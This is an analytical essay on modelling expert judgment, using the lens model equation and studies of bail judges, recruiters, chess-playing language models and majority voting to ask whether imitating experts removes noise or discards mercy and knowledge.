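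Researchers developing the sentencing guidelines of the 1970s fitted one equation to many judges, which averaged policies that sometimes conflicted. Bootstrapping can avoid this by fitting a separate model to each expert. Whether the model then outperforms the expert depends on the residual, the part of the expert's decisions that the model fails to predict. Leaving out the residual helps if it is mostly noise, but does harm if it contains knowledge.

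### Replacing an expert with a formula

The psychologist Robyn Dawes tried the technique on a graduate school's admissions committee, which had judged 111 applicants from four facts in each file. He used regression to find the weights on those facts that best reproduced the committee's judgments, which gave him a formula that could rate applicants in the committee's place. Professors later rated how well the students had done. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that the formula's correlation with the professors' ratings was 0.06 higher than the committee's.

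Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguished bootstrapping models from actuarial models, which researchers fit to outcomes. An actuarial model could reveal that a committee gives too much weight to test scores, whereas a bootstrapping model would repeat that mistake for every applicant. But the bootstrapping model would also apply the committee's good ideas just as consistently, which people rarely do. An admissions officer who values research experience may give it less weight late in the afternoon or after reading an impressive essay. These lapses largely cancel out when a regression estimates her usual weights from a hundred cases.

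In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked when a model of a person's judgments would predict better than that person. The answer follows from an equation psychologists worked out a few years earlier.

### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared the facts available to a judge, which he called cues, to a lens through which she views something she cannot observe directly, such as how an applicant will turn out. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the mathematical version of his model:

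achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Achievement is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes. To find the other terms, a researcher uses the same cues in two linear regressions, one to predict the outcomes and one to predict the judgments.

| Term | Definition | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re | Correlation between the outcomes and the regression's predictions of them | How predictable the outcomes are from the cues | 0.75 |
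| Rs | Correlation between the expert's judgments and the regression's predictions of them | How consistently the expert uses the cues | 0.8 |
| G | Correlation between the two sets of predictions | How well the expert's weights match the best ones | 0.7 |
| C | Correlation between the two sets of residuals | Valid knowledge that the model misses | 0.1 or 0.4 |

The derivation of the equation starts by rescaling the judgments and the outcomes so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Least-squares regression on the cues splits each judgment and each outcome into a predicted part and a residual. The residuals are uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both predicted parts. The correlation between judgments and outcomes is then the covariance of the two predicted parts plus the covariance of the two residuals. The predicted parts have standard deviations of Rs and Re and a correlation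 of G, so their covariance is G·Re·Rs. The residuals have standard deviations of √(1 − Rs²) and √(1 − Re²) and a correlation of C, which gives the second term.

Replacing the expert with her model removes the residual from her judgments, so the second term disappears. The model's judgments are perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1 and their correlation with the outcomes is G·Re.

With the example values, the model scores 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. The expert's use of the cues contributes only 0.525 × 0.8 = 0.42, because she applies her own policy inconsistently. If C is 0.1, her other knowledge adds 0.04 and she scores 0.46, so the model does better. If C is 0.4, it adds 0.16 and she scores 0.58, so replacing her with the model would reduce accuracy. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.26. This break-even value rises when outcomes are more predictable and falls when the expert is more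 consistent.

C is above zero when an expert's departures from her usual policy tend to be right. She may have noticed something that nobody recorded, or recognized that two facts matter more in combination than separately. In the example, her residual makes up 36% of the variance in her judgments (1 − 0.8²) whether C is 0.1 or 0.4. To find out how much of the residual is knowledge, the researcher needs the outcomes as well as her judgments and the cues.

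Achievement is a correlation, so errors that affect every case equally do not change it. An expert who overrates all applicants by ten points can have perfect achievement, and a model of her judgments will overrate them all too.

### How often the model does better

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. People's average achievement was 0.55, and the average for models of them was 0.64. The average C was only 0.05, so the typical residual contained little useful knowledge. However, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was zero in the many experiments for which it wasn't reported. That was reasonable for laboratory tasks in which the experimenter supplied every cue, but such tasks give people no chance to notice anything else.

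The average C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when people had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when they were given the values (0.03). Putting the average values into the equation gives about 0.48 for experts and 0.50 for their models, compared with 0.54 for novices and 0.67 for theirs. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from different studies, but it suggests that models improve much less on people who know the field. A sentencing judge, who has to assess remorse or hardship herself during a hearing, is closer to the experts in these studies than to a novice who is given the cue values.

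Kaufmann and Wittmann concentrated on realistic tasks and left out studies in which people received feedback on their accuracy. They too found that models did better on average, but found no clear evidence that the expert's level of experience made a difference. The gains were usually small. For executives predicting advertising sales for *Time* magazine, the model's correlation was 0.07 higher than theirs. In ten of the 39 comparisons that Kaufmann and Wittmann list under medicine, business, education and psychology, the people did better than their models. These people included managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed (by 0.08) and clinicians estimating IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests (by 0.14 and 0.17).

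Bootstrapping also worked better when researchers compared judgments with an objective outcome, such as whether a company went bankrupt, than when they used a test score or somebody's opinion. In one study with a subjective measure, 40 family doctors decided whether to prescribe antidepressants to patients described on paper. An expert on the treatment guidelines supplied the correct answers, and the doctors' decisions matched them slightly better than those of their models did.

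### Random weights

If models do better mainly because they are consistent, it should not matter much which weights they use. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested this with assessments of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates rated each candidate on seven qualities, including leadership, communication and motivation, and then gave an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared these overall ratings with formulas that combined the same seven scores using random positive weights. In one version, they drew 10,000 sets of weights and applied each set to every candidate. In another, they drew new weights for each candidate, so the formula was as inconsistent as possible.

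The table shows the correlation between each method's ratings and the candidates' later performance, as judged by their supervisors.

| Method | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for all candidates (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
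| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Weights that best fit the outcomes | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Random weights applied consistently to every candidate beat the psychologists in 77% of the draws at Company A and in every draw at Company B. The psychologists at Company B did hardly better than a formula that changed its weights for each candidate. Yu and Kuncel's figures may exaggerate how inconsistent individual psychologists are. They had to pool 23 to 30 psychologists in each sample, so differences between psychologists also lowered the correlation.

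This result supports the value of consistency, but it weakens the claim that a model captures an expert's wisdom. If nearly any positive weights work well enough, copying the expert's own weights adds little. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes called a model "improper" if its weights came from anything other than the best fit to the outcomes. Equal weights and weights copied from an expert are both improper in this sense. The psychologists contributed mainly by supplying the seven scores. People also had to decide which qualities to measure and know that more of each was better, since Yu and Kuncel allowed only positive weights.

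No set of weights can account for a fact that is missing from the formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken-leg" cues. A formula may predict correctly every week that a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts can spot such cues, but they argue that real ones are rare and that people see them too often, because an unusual fact makes a compelling story. Over many cases, the false alarms reduce accuracy more than the real cues improve it. This is a good argument for a company that wants the best average performance from its managers, but a weaker one for a court, where a single badly wrong sentence is an injustice even if the average improves.

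### Learning from biased recruiters

Bootstrapping removes an expert's inconsistency but keeps her biases. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) showed how a model can also lose some of the bias if its training data include the outcomes of the decisions.

In his theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Suppose one candidate from a famous university has a 30% chance of passing the interview, and another from an obscure university has a 60% chance. The recruiter prefers famous universities, but her mood or the weather sometimes leads her to choose the other candidate. The company records only whether each candidate received a job offer, so a candidate she never interviewed looks the same as one who failed.

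If she picks the obscure university 40% of the time, 24% of its candidates get offers (0.4 × 0.6), compared with 18% from the famous one (0.6 × 0.3). A model trained to predict offers will therefore choose the obscure university every time, and the share of interviews that end in an offer will rise from 42% to 60%. But if she picks the obscure university only 20% of the time, the figures are 12% and 24%. The model will then always choose the famous university, and that share will fall from 36% to 30%, because the better candidates lose the occasional chance that the recruiter's lapses gave them.

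If the better candidates pass with probability p₁ and the others with probability p₀, the data favor the better ones only when the recruiter picks them more than p₀/(p₀ + p₁) of the time, which is a third in this example. The larger the difference in ability, the less noise is needed. Some bias usually remains above this threshold. If the recruiter picks the obscure university 40% of the time, its candidates look a third more promising than the others in the data, although they are twice as likely to pass.

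A strict imitator would learn none of this. If it were trained to predict whom the recruiter interviews and always took the likelier choice, it would pick the candidate from the famous university in both cases. The improvement comes from the interview results. Cowgill also shows that a model that corrects bias in this way will fit the historical records poorly, because noisy decisions are hard to predict. Engineers who look for settings where their models fit well will tend to find those where the models preserve bias.

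Cowgill tested the theory at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. Of about 40,000 new applicants, the algorithm gave roughly 800 at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, went straight to an interview, while the rest went through the usual human screeners. The interviewers did not know about the experiment. Cowgill could then estimate the performance of candidates whom the algorithm approved but the screeners would have rejected.

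These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations on rough measures such as lines of code. Many lacked a referral or a previous job, or had a degree from a less prestigious university. The gains were largest for the kinds of candidates whom the screeners usually rejected but treated inconsistently, as the theory predicts.

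The theory assumes that the recruiter's lapses are unrelated to the candidates' ability. If she chose candidates from the obscure university only when something in their applications impressed her, their results would be a poor guide to the university's other applicants. The theory also assumes that the interviewers are reasonably fair. In the example, if they wrongly failed more than half of the good candidates from the obscure university, its recorded pass rate would fall below the famous university's 30%. A model would then prefer the famous university's candidates even if the recruiter had chosen by tossing a coin.

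### Majority voting in a chess model

Language models learn from the writing of many people and can outperform them without any record of results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Transcendence* by training small language models on chess games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character in a game's written record, without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

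The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model samples moves in the proportions it has learned. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and 5% choose each of twelve worse moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the figure to 84%. Near zero, the model nearly always plays the best move. Lowering the temperature thus works like a vote among the players in which the most popular move wins.

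Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best person in its training data, because its average score is the average of everyone's scores. At a temperature near zero, their chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably ones where a weak player is liable to blunder. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. These players' moves varied less, and Zhang and colleagues think too many of their remaining mistakes were shared. They also note that the method only removes errors, so it gives no evidence that a model can find ideas beyond any human player.

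In later work by the same group, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this effect by training a language model on invented facts from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts correctly. At a temperature of zero, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. This was possible because the experts made independent mistakes. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. If those 80 had shared one misconception, their wrong answer would have been by far the most common. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority verdicts, also relies on independent mistakes.

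Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to outperform its sources, which works even when most people share a mistake. If lawyers write most of the text about law and doctors most of the text about medicine, a model that imitates all of it will mostly imitate experts on each subject. This requires people to contribute more where they know more. Courts that assign cases at random don't meet this condition, since a judge who understands addiction unusually well hears no more drug cases than her colleagues.

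Engineers can also estimate who is most reliable and give that person's decisions more weight. *REALM* (2026), a method for training language models, treats each annotator's label as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess, and infers each annotator's skill from the labels alone. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimated the skill of two demonstrators in a simulated robot-control task as 0.101 and 0.899, when the true values were 0.1 and 0.9. Such precision is possible when one answer is best and the others are mistakes, which was true by design in this simulation.

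### Mercy has no later outcome

All these studies had outcomes that could be checked, such as whether managers succeeded or chess players won. To apply the lens model equation to mercy, the outcome would have to be the sentence each defendant ought to have received, which nobody can look up. A researcher could still calculate Rs, because it depends only on the judge's sentences and the recorded facts, but Re, G and C would have no values. If 36% of the variance in a judge's sentences were residual, it could come from fatigue or from well-judged exceptions, and no calculation could show which side of the break-even point she was on.

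Outcomes are needed to show that a model outperforms the people it copies, even when they weren't needed to train it. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 people to estimate average monthly temperatures in cities around the world and gave them no feedback. Models fitted to these estimates were more accurate than the estimates, and the gain was largest for cities in the southern hemisphere, which the American participants found hardest. Hardy and colleagues could establish this only by comparing the models and the estimates with forty years of weather records.

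A court could use reoffending as a substitute outcome. This is a reasonable way to test leniency based on a judge's belief that a young burglar will reform, but not mercy towards Tasioulas's bereaved father, because his later conduct can't show whether full punishment would have been cruel. Bail is more promising because a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. However, a model of bail judges has no such outcome for the people they detained.

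Agreement with other judges is a worse substitute. In the invented court where four judges in ten spare carers on principle, a majority vote would spare no carers. A method that infers each judge's skill from agreement would probably give the lenient judges even less weight. Carers are a tenth of the defendants, so the lenient judges would match the majority in 90% of their cases and the strict judges in all of them. The method would treat the lenient judges' disagreements as random guessing and rate those judges as slightly less competent.

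Removing one judge's inconsistency seems easier to defend, because she would be held only to her own standards. This defense works when her judgments scatter around a correct answer, like repeated guesses at a temperature. But for the judge who spares carers on four days out of ten, a model fitted by squared error would recommend 16.8 months every time. She might reject that recommendation on any day, even though it is consistent. Yu and Kuncel suggest showing experts the weights a model has inferred from their judgments. A judge who saw that she treated identical carers so differently could decide which sentence she believed in, and her answer would be better evidence of her views than the average.

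Cowgill's work suggests one more use for the inconsistency. If chance decides whether a carer gets 6 months or 24, a court can compare what happened to the two groups and their families, as a medical trial would. It could learn how often carers who got 6 months were home before the parent died, and who looked after the parents of those who got 24. A strict judge who had assumed that relatives or social services would step in might change her mind if she learned that they seldom did. The same finding would give no reason to reconsider to a judge who already knew this and still thought the crime deserved 24 months.

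## What predictive models of bail judges miss

Soon after an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. She is supposed to predict what the defendant would do if released, without considering guilt or punishment. If she releases him, the court later finds out whether he came back. Researchers can therefore ask whether the residual in bail decisions contains useful knowledge, which C measures in the lens model equation.

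Courts learn whether defendants return for trial only if they were released. Suppose a judge jails a man because he has told her he means to leave town. Nobody will know whether he would have returned. A researcher might estimate this from released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal history, but those facts don't include the judge's reason for jailing him. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their co-authors call this the selective labels problem, and they designed their study of New York's judges around it.

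### A model of New York's judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. The judges released about 74% of defendants, and 15% of those released failed to appear.

The researchers trained one model to predict missed court dates and another to predict whether a judge would release the defendant. The second model, which they call the "predicted judge", used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. They did not train it on what defendants did after release.

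To compare this model with real judges, the researchers relied on New York's roughly random assignment of cases. They began with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, and the outcomes for all these people were known. They then used the model to choose which of them to jail as well, starting with those it rated most likely to be jailed. This avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because jailing someone who was in fact released only removes any court date he missed from the count.

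The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and missed court dates fell by 9.9%. The predicted judge would have cut missed court dates by 13.4% with the same increase in jailing, or by 9.9% with an increase of only 4.7 points.

Judges have all the information the model uses, and they also see the defendant and hear the lawyers. If this extra information had helped them on balance, they should have done better than the model, but they did not. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded influences on judges, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, "create noise, not signal".

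Removing the residual achieved roughly half the gain from jailing people in order of their predicted risk. The other half presumably comes from correcting mistakes that judges make consistently, which the predicted judge copies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one such mistake in the New York data. Judges were too ready to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to jail low-risk defendants whose charge was serious.

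### Whether the New York residual is only noise

The phrase "noise, not signal" overstates the result. In the lens model, a judge can be less accurate than a model of her decisions even if her residual, the part the model doesn't capture, contains some knowledge. The comparison measures the net effect over hundreds of thousands of cases, so some judges may have noticed something important in some of them.

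Part of the residual also has nothing to do with the judge's opinion of the defendant. New York judges often set bail, and the researchers counted defendants who did not post it as jailed. Two men with the same bail could therefore have different outcomes because only one had a relative with savings. The researchers checked whether judges were misjudging defendants' finances rather than their risk. Among people released without having to pay, the riskiest 1% still committed violations at a rate of about 59%, so judges were misjudging risk too. This check does not show how much of the residual came from differences in ability to pay.

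A more basic objection is that judges may have been pursuing other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem "omitted payoff bias", and they chose to study bail because the law limits what judges may consider. They say it would be foolish to claim an improvement in sentencing just because a model predicts reoffending better, since a sentence also depends on factors like retribution and remorse. For bail, they checked two other likely aims and found that jailing people by their risk of missing court would also have reduced arrests for the most serious violent crimes, and that the model could achieve its gains without increasing racial disparities in jail.

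Kleinberg and colleagues could not check whether judges were sparing people with jobs or families, because the data did not include either. They instead cited a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines, which the researchers take as a sign that the judges had not already been achieving their own aims. But a recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because a judge who follows official advice has an excuse if the person released commits a crime.

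Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ashesh Rambachan reached more cautious results when he reanalysed the New York data while assuming less about what judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Whether an algorithm would do better in every case depended on how one valued the different outcomes.

If a judge releases a woman so that she can nurse her dying father, and she then misses a hearing because she can't leave him, the New York comparison counts the release as an error. A judge who followed state law strictly would have to agree. But counting missed court dates can't show whether mercy was behind any of the judges' unexplained decisions.

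### Reading the unexplained cases in Harris County

Kleinberg and colleagues measured the effect of the unrecorded influences without identifying them. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the court's forms to find out what they were. They studied Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Since a legal settlement in 2019, most people arrested there for misdemeanours (minor crimes) have been released without a hearing. Those in six categories, including domestic violence and repeated drunk driving, go before a magistrate. The magistrate can grant a personal bond, which is a promise to return that requires no payment in advance, or demand a secured bond, which the defendant must pay for.

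The study covers 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and early 2025. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the decisions. These figures exclude more than 34,000 cases, mostly ones in which a magistrate had approved release on paper without a hearing, so the data contain few of the court's routine releases.

The researchers modeled each magistrate's decisions with decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has more than one earlier warrant, that ends in a prediction. Several trees often fit a magistrate's decisions about equally well, so the researchers collected every small tree that scored within 1% of the best. They called a case "unexplainable" if all of the magistrate's collected trees got it wrong. About 18% of cases were unexplainable, ranging from 2% for one magistrate to 33% for another.

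The researchers read the court forms for 100 of these cases and found three kinds of explanation.

- **Form errors.** In one case, the database said that the magistrate had granted a personal bond, but her comments argued against it. Someone had ticked more than one box.
- **Records from elsewhere.** One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody in another jurisdiction. The magistrate knew this and released him, but the county's database did not include it.
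- **Details heard in court.** Two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate released the first on a personal bond and not the second.

Manchanda and colleagues described all 100 cases as unexplainable "due to noise". They then removed every unexplainable case, including the thousands they had not read, and based most of their conclusions on trees fitted to the remaining cases.

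### Whether those cases were noise

This description fits the form errors, since the database recorded a decision the magistrate didn't make, but it fits the missing records less well. A magistrate who knows about a defendant's time in custody elsewhere may be applying her usual rule to better information, and a fuller database might let a tree predict her decision.

The two assaults were different cases that looked alike in the database, so the magistrate's decisions in them were not noise. The magistrate weighed how badly each man had hurt his victims, which is the kind of individual judgment that discretion exists to allow. The study was meant to test whether magistrates follow rules or respond to the particulars of each case, so removing such decisions as noise partly settles the question in favour of rules.

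In the invented court with the carers, when the data omit caring, every good tree predicts 24 months for all 1,000 defendants and is wrong about the 40 carers who got 6 months. Those 40 cases are therefore unexplainable. Once a researcher removes them, the tree's accuracy rises from 96% to 100%, and the court seems to follow a rule without exception. A model trained with log loss would give each defendant a 4% chance of leniency before the removal and no chance afterwards, so its predictions would no longer show that the court was sometimes lenient.

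Manchanda and colleagues remove these cases because a tree might otherwise attribute the effect of an unrecorded fact to a recorded one that accompanied it, much as a regression without race attributes part of race's effect to earlier convictions. But their procedure selects cases by how they turned out, not by what the database lacked. If an unrecorded brutal detail leads a magistrate to refuse bail to a man, and the trees predicted refusal anyway, his case stays in the data. The remaining cases therefore still reflect unrecorded facts, but only where those facts favored the decision the trees predicted.

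The hand-reading also has limits. The researchers do not say how many of the 100 cases fell into each group, so readers cannot tell how much of the 18% was individual judgment. Nor did they read a comparison sample of cases that the trees predicted correctly, which might contain just as many vivid details. The forms are also unlikely to reveal occasion noise, since magistrates would not record that they were tired. Finally, the rules required magistrates to give reasons, spoken or written, only when they demanded a secured bond, so the forms are a poorer source on leniency than on severity.

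### How accurate the trees were

After the removal, the trees matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Manchanda and colleagues conclude that the magistrates generally behave like simple algorithms. But always predicting refusal would be right in 82.5% of all cases, and in about the same share of the remaining ones, because the removal hardly changed the ratio of releases to refusals.

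The table compares trees from before and after the removal for four magistrates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of refusals and the percentage of releases that the tree predicts correctly. A tree that always predicted refusal would score 50%.

| Magistrate | Accuracy of the best tree, all cases | Accuracy of the later tree, remaining cases | Balanced accuracy of the later tree |
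|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 84% | 82% |
| 2 | 70% | 77% | 75% |
| 4 | 66% | 92% | 93% |
| 16 | 83% | 92% | 93% |

Removing those cases could by itself account for the improvement for Magistrate 4. A decision tree that gets 66 of 100 cases right will score 92% if the researchers stop counting 28 of the cases it got wrong.

Before the removal, the best trees were right between 61% and 99% of the time, and only eight of the 21 did better than 82.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to the trees, because the researchers had set the algorithm to treat releases and refusals as equally important. A tree fitted this way finds more of the releases but makes extra mistakes about refusals. A better benchmark would be each magistrate's own refusal rate, since someone who refuses nearly everybody is easy to predict. The balanced figures suggest that the trees found real regularities, at least in the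 remaining cases, but they do not show that a few simple rules account for 85% of these magistrates' decisions. If a later tree is right about 85% of the remaining cases and wrong about all the removed ones, it is right about 70% of the whole caseload.

The trees may also have captured bias. Age was among the most important facts for all 21 magistrates, and whether the defendant was Black was among the top 15 for 12 of them. This does not prove discrimination, because race may stand in for something else that the magistrates considered. But if some of them did treat Black defendants more harshly, that bias would be in the predictable part of their decisions, which an imitator learns. A sympathetic response to an unusual story would be in the part that the researchers discarded.

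### How often the magistrates agreed

No two magistrates decided the same case, so Manchanda and colleagues compared similar ones. About 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates, they matched a case decided by one magistrate with a similar case decided by the same magistrate and another decided by the other. Individual magistrates reached the same result in two similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

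Chance agreement is 50% only if releases and refusals are equally common. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of defendants at random, without looking at the files, would agree 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). By that standard, 76% self-consistency is only slightly better than chance, and 55% is worse.

Differences in overall severity could explain much of this. Suppose one magistrate refuses bail to 95% of defendants and another to 55%, and both choose those defendants at random. The first would agree with herself 90.5% of the time and the second 50.5%, for an average of 70.5%. They would agree with each other 54.5% of the time. That 16-point difference is most of the gap that the researchers found, even though neither magistrate considers the facts of any case. The real gap is therefore good evidence that it matters which magistrate a defendant gets, but weak evidence that each magistrate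 follows a rule of her own.

The trees also give some evidence of pattern noise. The trees fitted to Magistrates 4 and 9 made different predictions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. But this compares the models' predictions, not the magistrates' decisions about the same defendants. The magistrates also had somewhat different caseloads. A program that used a case's recorded facts to predict which magistrate had handled it had a balanced accuracy of about 13%, compared with 5% by chance.

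### Judges who override an algorithm

Court forms can show what a magistrate noticed, but not whether noticing it improved her decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses defendants' later conduct to test this in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where an algorithm gives bail judges a risk score and recommends release or detention. Judges can override the algorithm, and they did so for 12% of the defendants it would have released and 54% of those it would have detained, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

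A judge might override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Some of those defendants had been jailed, so the researchers estimated what they would have done if released by comparing judges who had been randomly assigned similar cases.

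About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. But about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so they must have had useful information that it lacked.

The researchers then fitted new models to the judges' own decisions, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The skilled judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the less skilled judges did worse than theirs. In lens-model terms, the skilled judges' residuals contained enough knowledge to outweigh their inconsistency. Kleinberg and colleagues could easily have missed such judges in New York, because they compared their models of individual judges with judges in general, not with the judge each model was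 meant to copy.

Skilled and less skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city used the recorded facts in much the same way but differed in how they used everything else. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also became stricter after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. Skilled judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and they more often ordered treatment or counselling instead of requiring money.

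A model that pools all these judges would learn mostly from the 90%. Fitting a separate model to each skilled judge would not solve the problem, because the model would leave out what makes her better than the algorithm. An engineer would need to record the facts she considers, such as a defendant's addiction or lack of money, and train the model on those too.

"Skill" here means only success in preventing misconduct, which is all the law in this city allows bail judges to consider. The results were similar for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges were just favouring one of these groups. But such checks can't detect compassion for a defendant's unrecorded private troubles. Judges also follow or ignore an algorithm for less admirable reasons. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie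 and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to accept a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

### Leniency towards young defendants

Virginia judges overrode a risk score in a way that does look principled. In the early 2000s, the state began giving judges a score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, so that those at low risk could avoid prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that the scores influenced sentences, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

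One reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores because they reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. In the simulation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with an actual rise of 4 points. Their sentences became 53% longer relative to those of older defendants, compared with an actual increase of 12%.

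Stevenson and Doleac connect this leniency to a long tradition of treating young offenders as less to blame, though a researcher who assumed that judges cared only about reoffending would count much of it as error. They suspect that the same reluctance to jail the young affects bail, and that earlier studies, including the one in New York, therefore exaggerated how badly judges predict. Their point weakens the comparison between New York's judges and the model that predicted missed court dates, but it has much less effect on the comparison with the predicted judge. That model's inputs included each defendant's age, so it would have learned any steady leniency towards the young, and it still did better than the judges.

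Virginia's young defendants differ from the carer because their age was in the data and judges responded to it in a consistent direction, so a model trained to imitate the judges could learn to be lenient with them. A model trained on the same files to predict reoffending would instead recommend prison more often for the young. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac note that strictly following the algorithm would also have had the benefit of incarcerating fewer people overall.

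A model that imitated the judges would reproduce their racial disparities as well as their leniency towards youth. In the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-risk white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Both patterns are consistent enough for a model to learn, and neither would show up as noise. To keep one and remove the other, someone has to decide that youth is a good reason for a shorter sentence and that race is not.

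## Combining judgments from many people by vote

A natural way to decide which reasons for leniency a court or a model should respect is to have many people vote. Voting can also reduce noise, because one judge's mistake rarely changes the result. But the group has to choose whether to vote on decisions or on the reasons for them, and the two can give opposite results.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

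In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a majority vote can be more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant's remorse is genuine, and each is right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 judges the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

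Under the theorem, voting lowers accuracy when judges do worse than a coin toss. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel is almost always wrong.

Condorcet's jury theorem requires that exactly one of two options be objectively correct and that the voters be competent and independent (Dietrich 2008). Dietrich argues that no single interpretation of probability justifies both competence and independence, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call the tension between them fundamental.

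Judges who rely on the same evidence tend to be wrong together. Suppose a probation officer's report misleads them in one case out of five, and each judge is right 20% of the time in those cases and 70% of the time in the others. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but a panel of 101 would be right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if their errors were independent across all cases. Adding more judges would not help, because when the report is misleading, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, even if their errors within those cases are independent.

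The arithmetic of voting is the same even for questions that may have no correct answer, such as whether a court should be lenient to a carer. In the invented court, 40% of judges give a carer 6 months and the rest give 24. If three judges drawn at random from a large court decided each carer's sentence by majority vote, 35 carers in 100 would get 6 months instead of 40. With 11 judges the number would fall to about 25, and with 101 to about 2. Sentences would then be far more consistent, but only because almost no carer would get the shorter one, whether or not the lenient judges were right.

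### Judges who consulted each other

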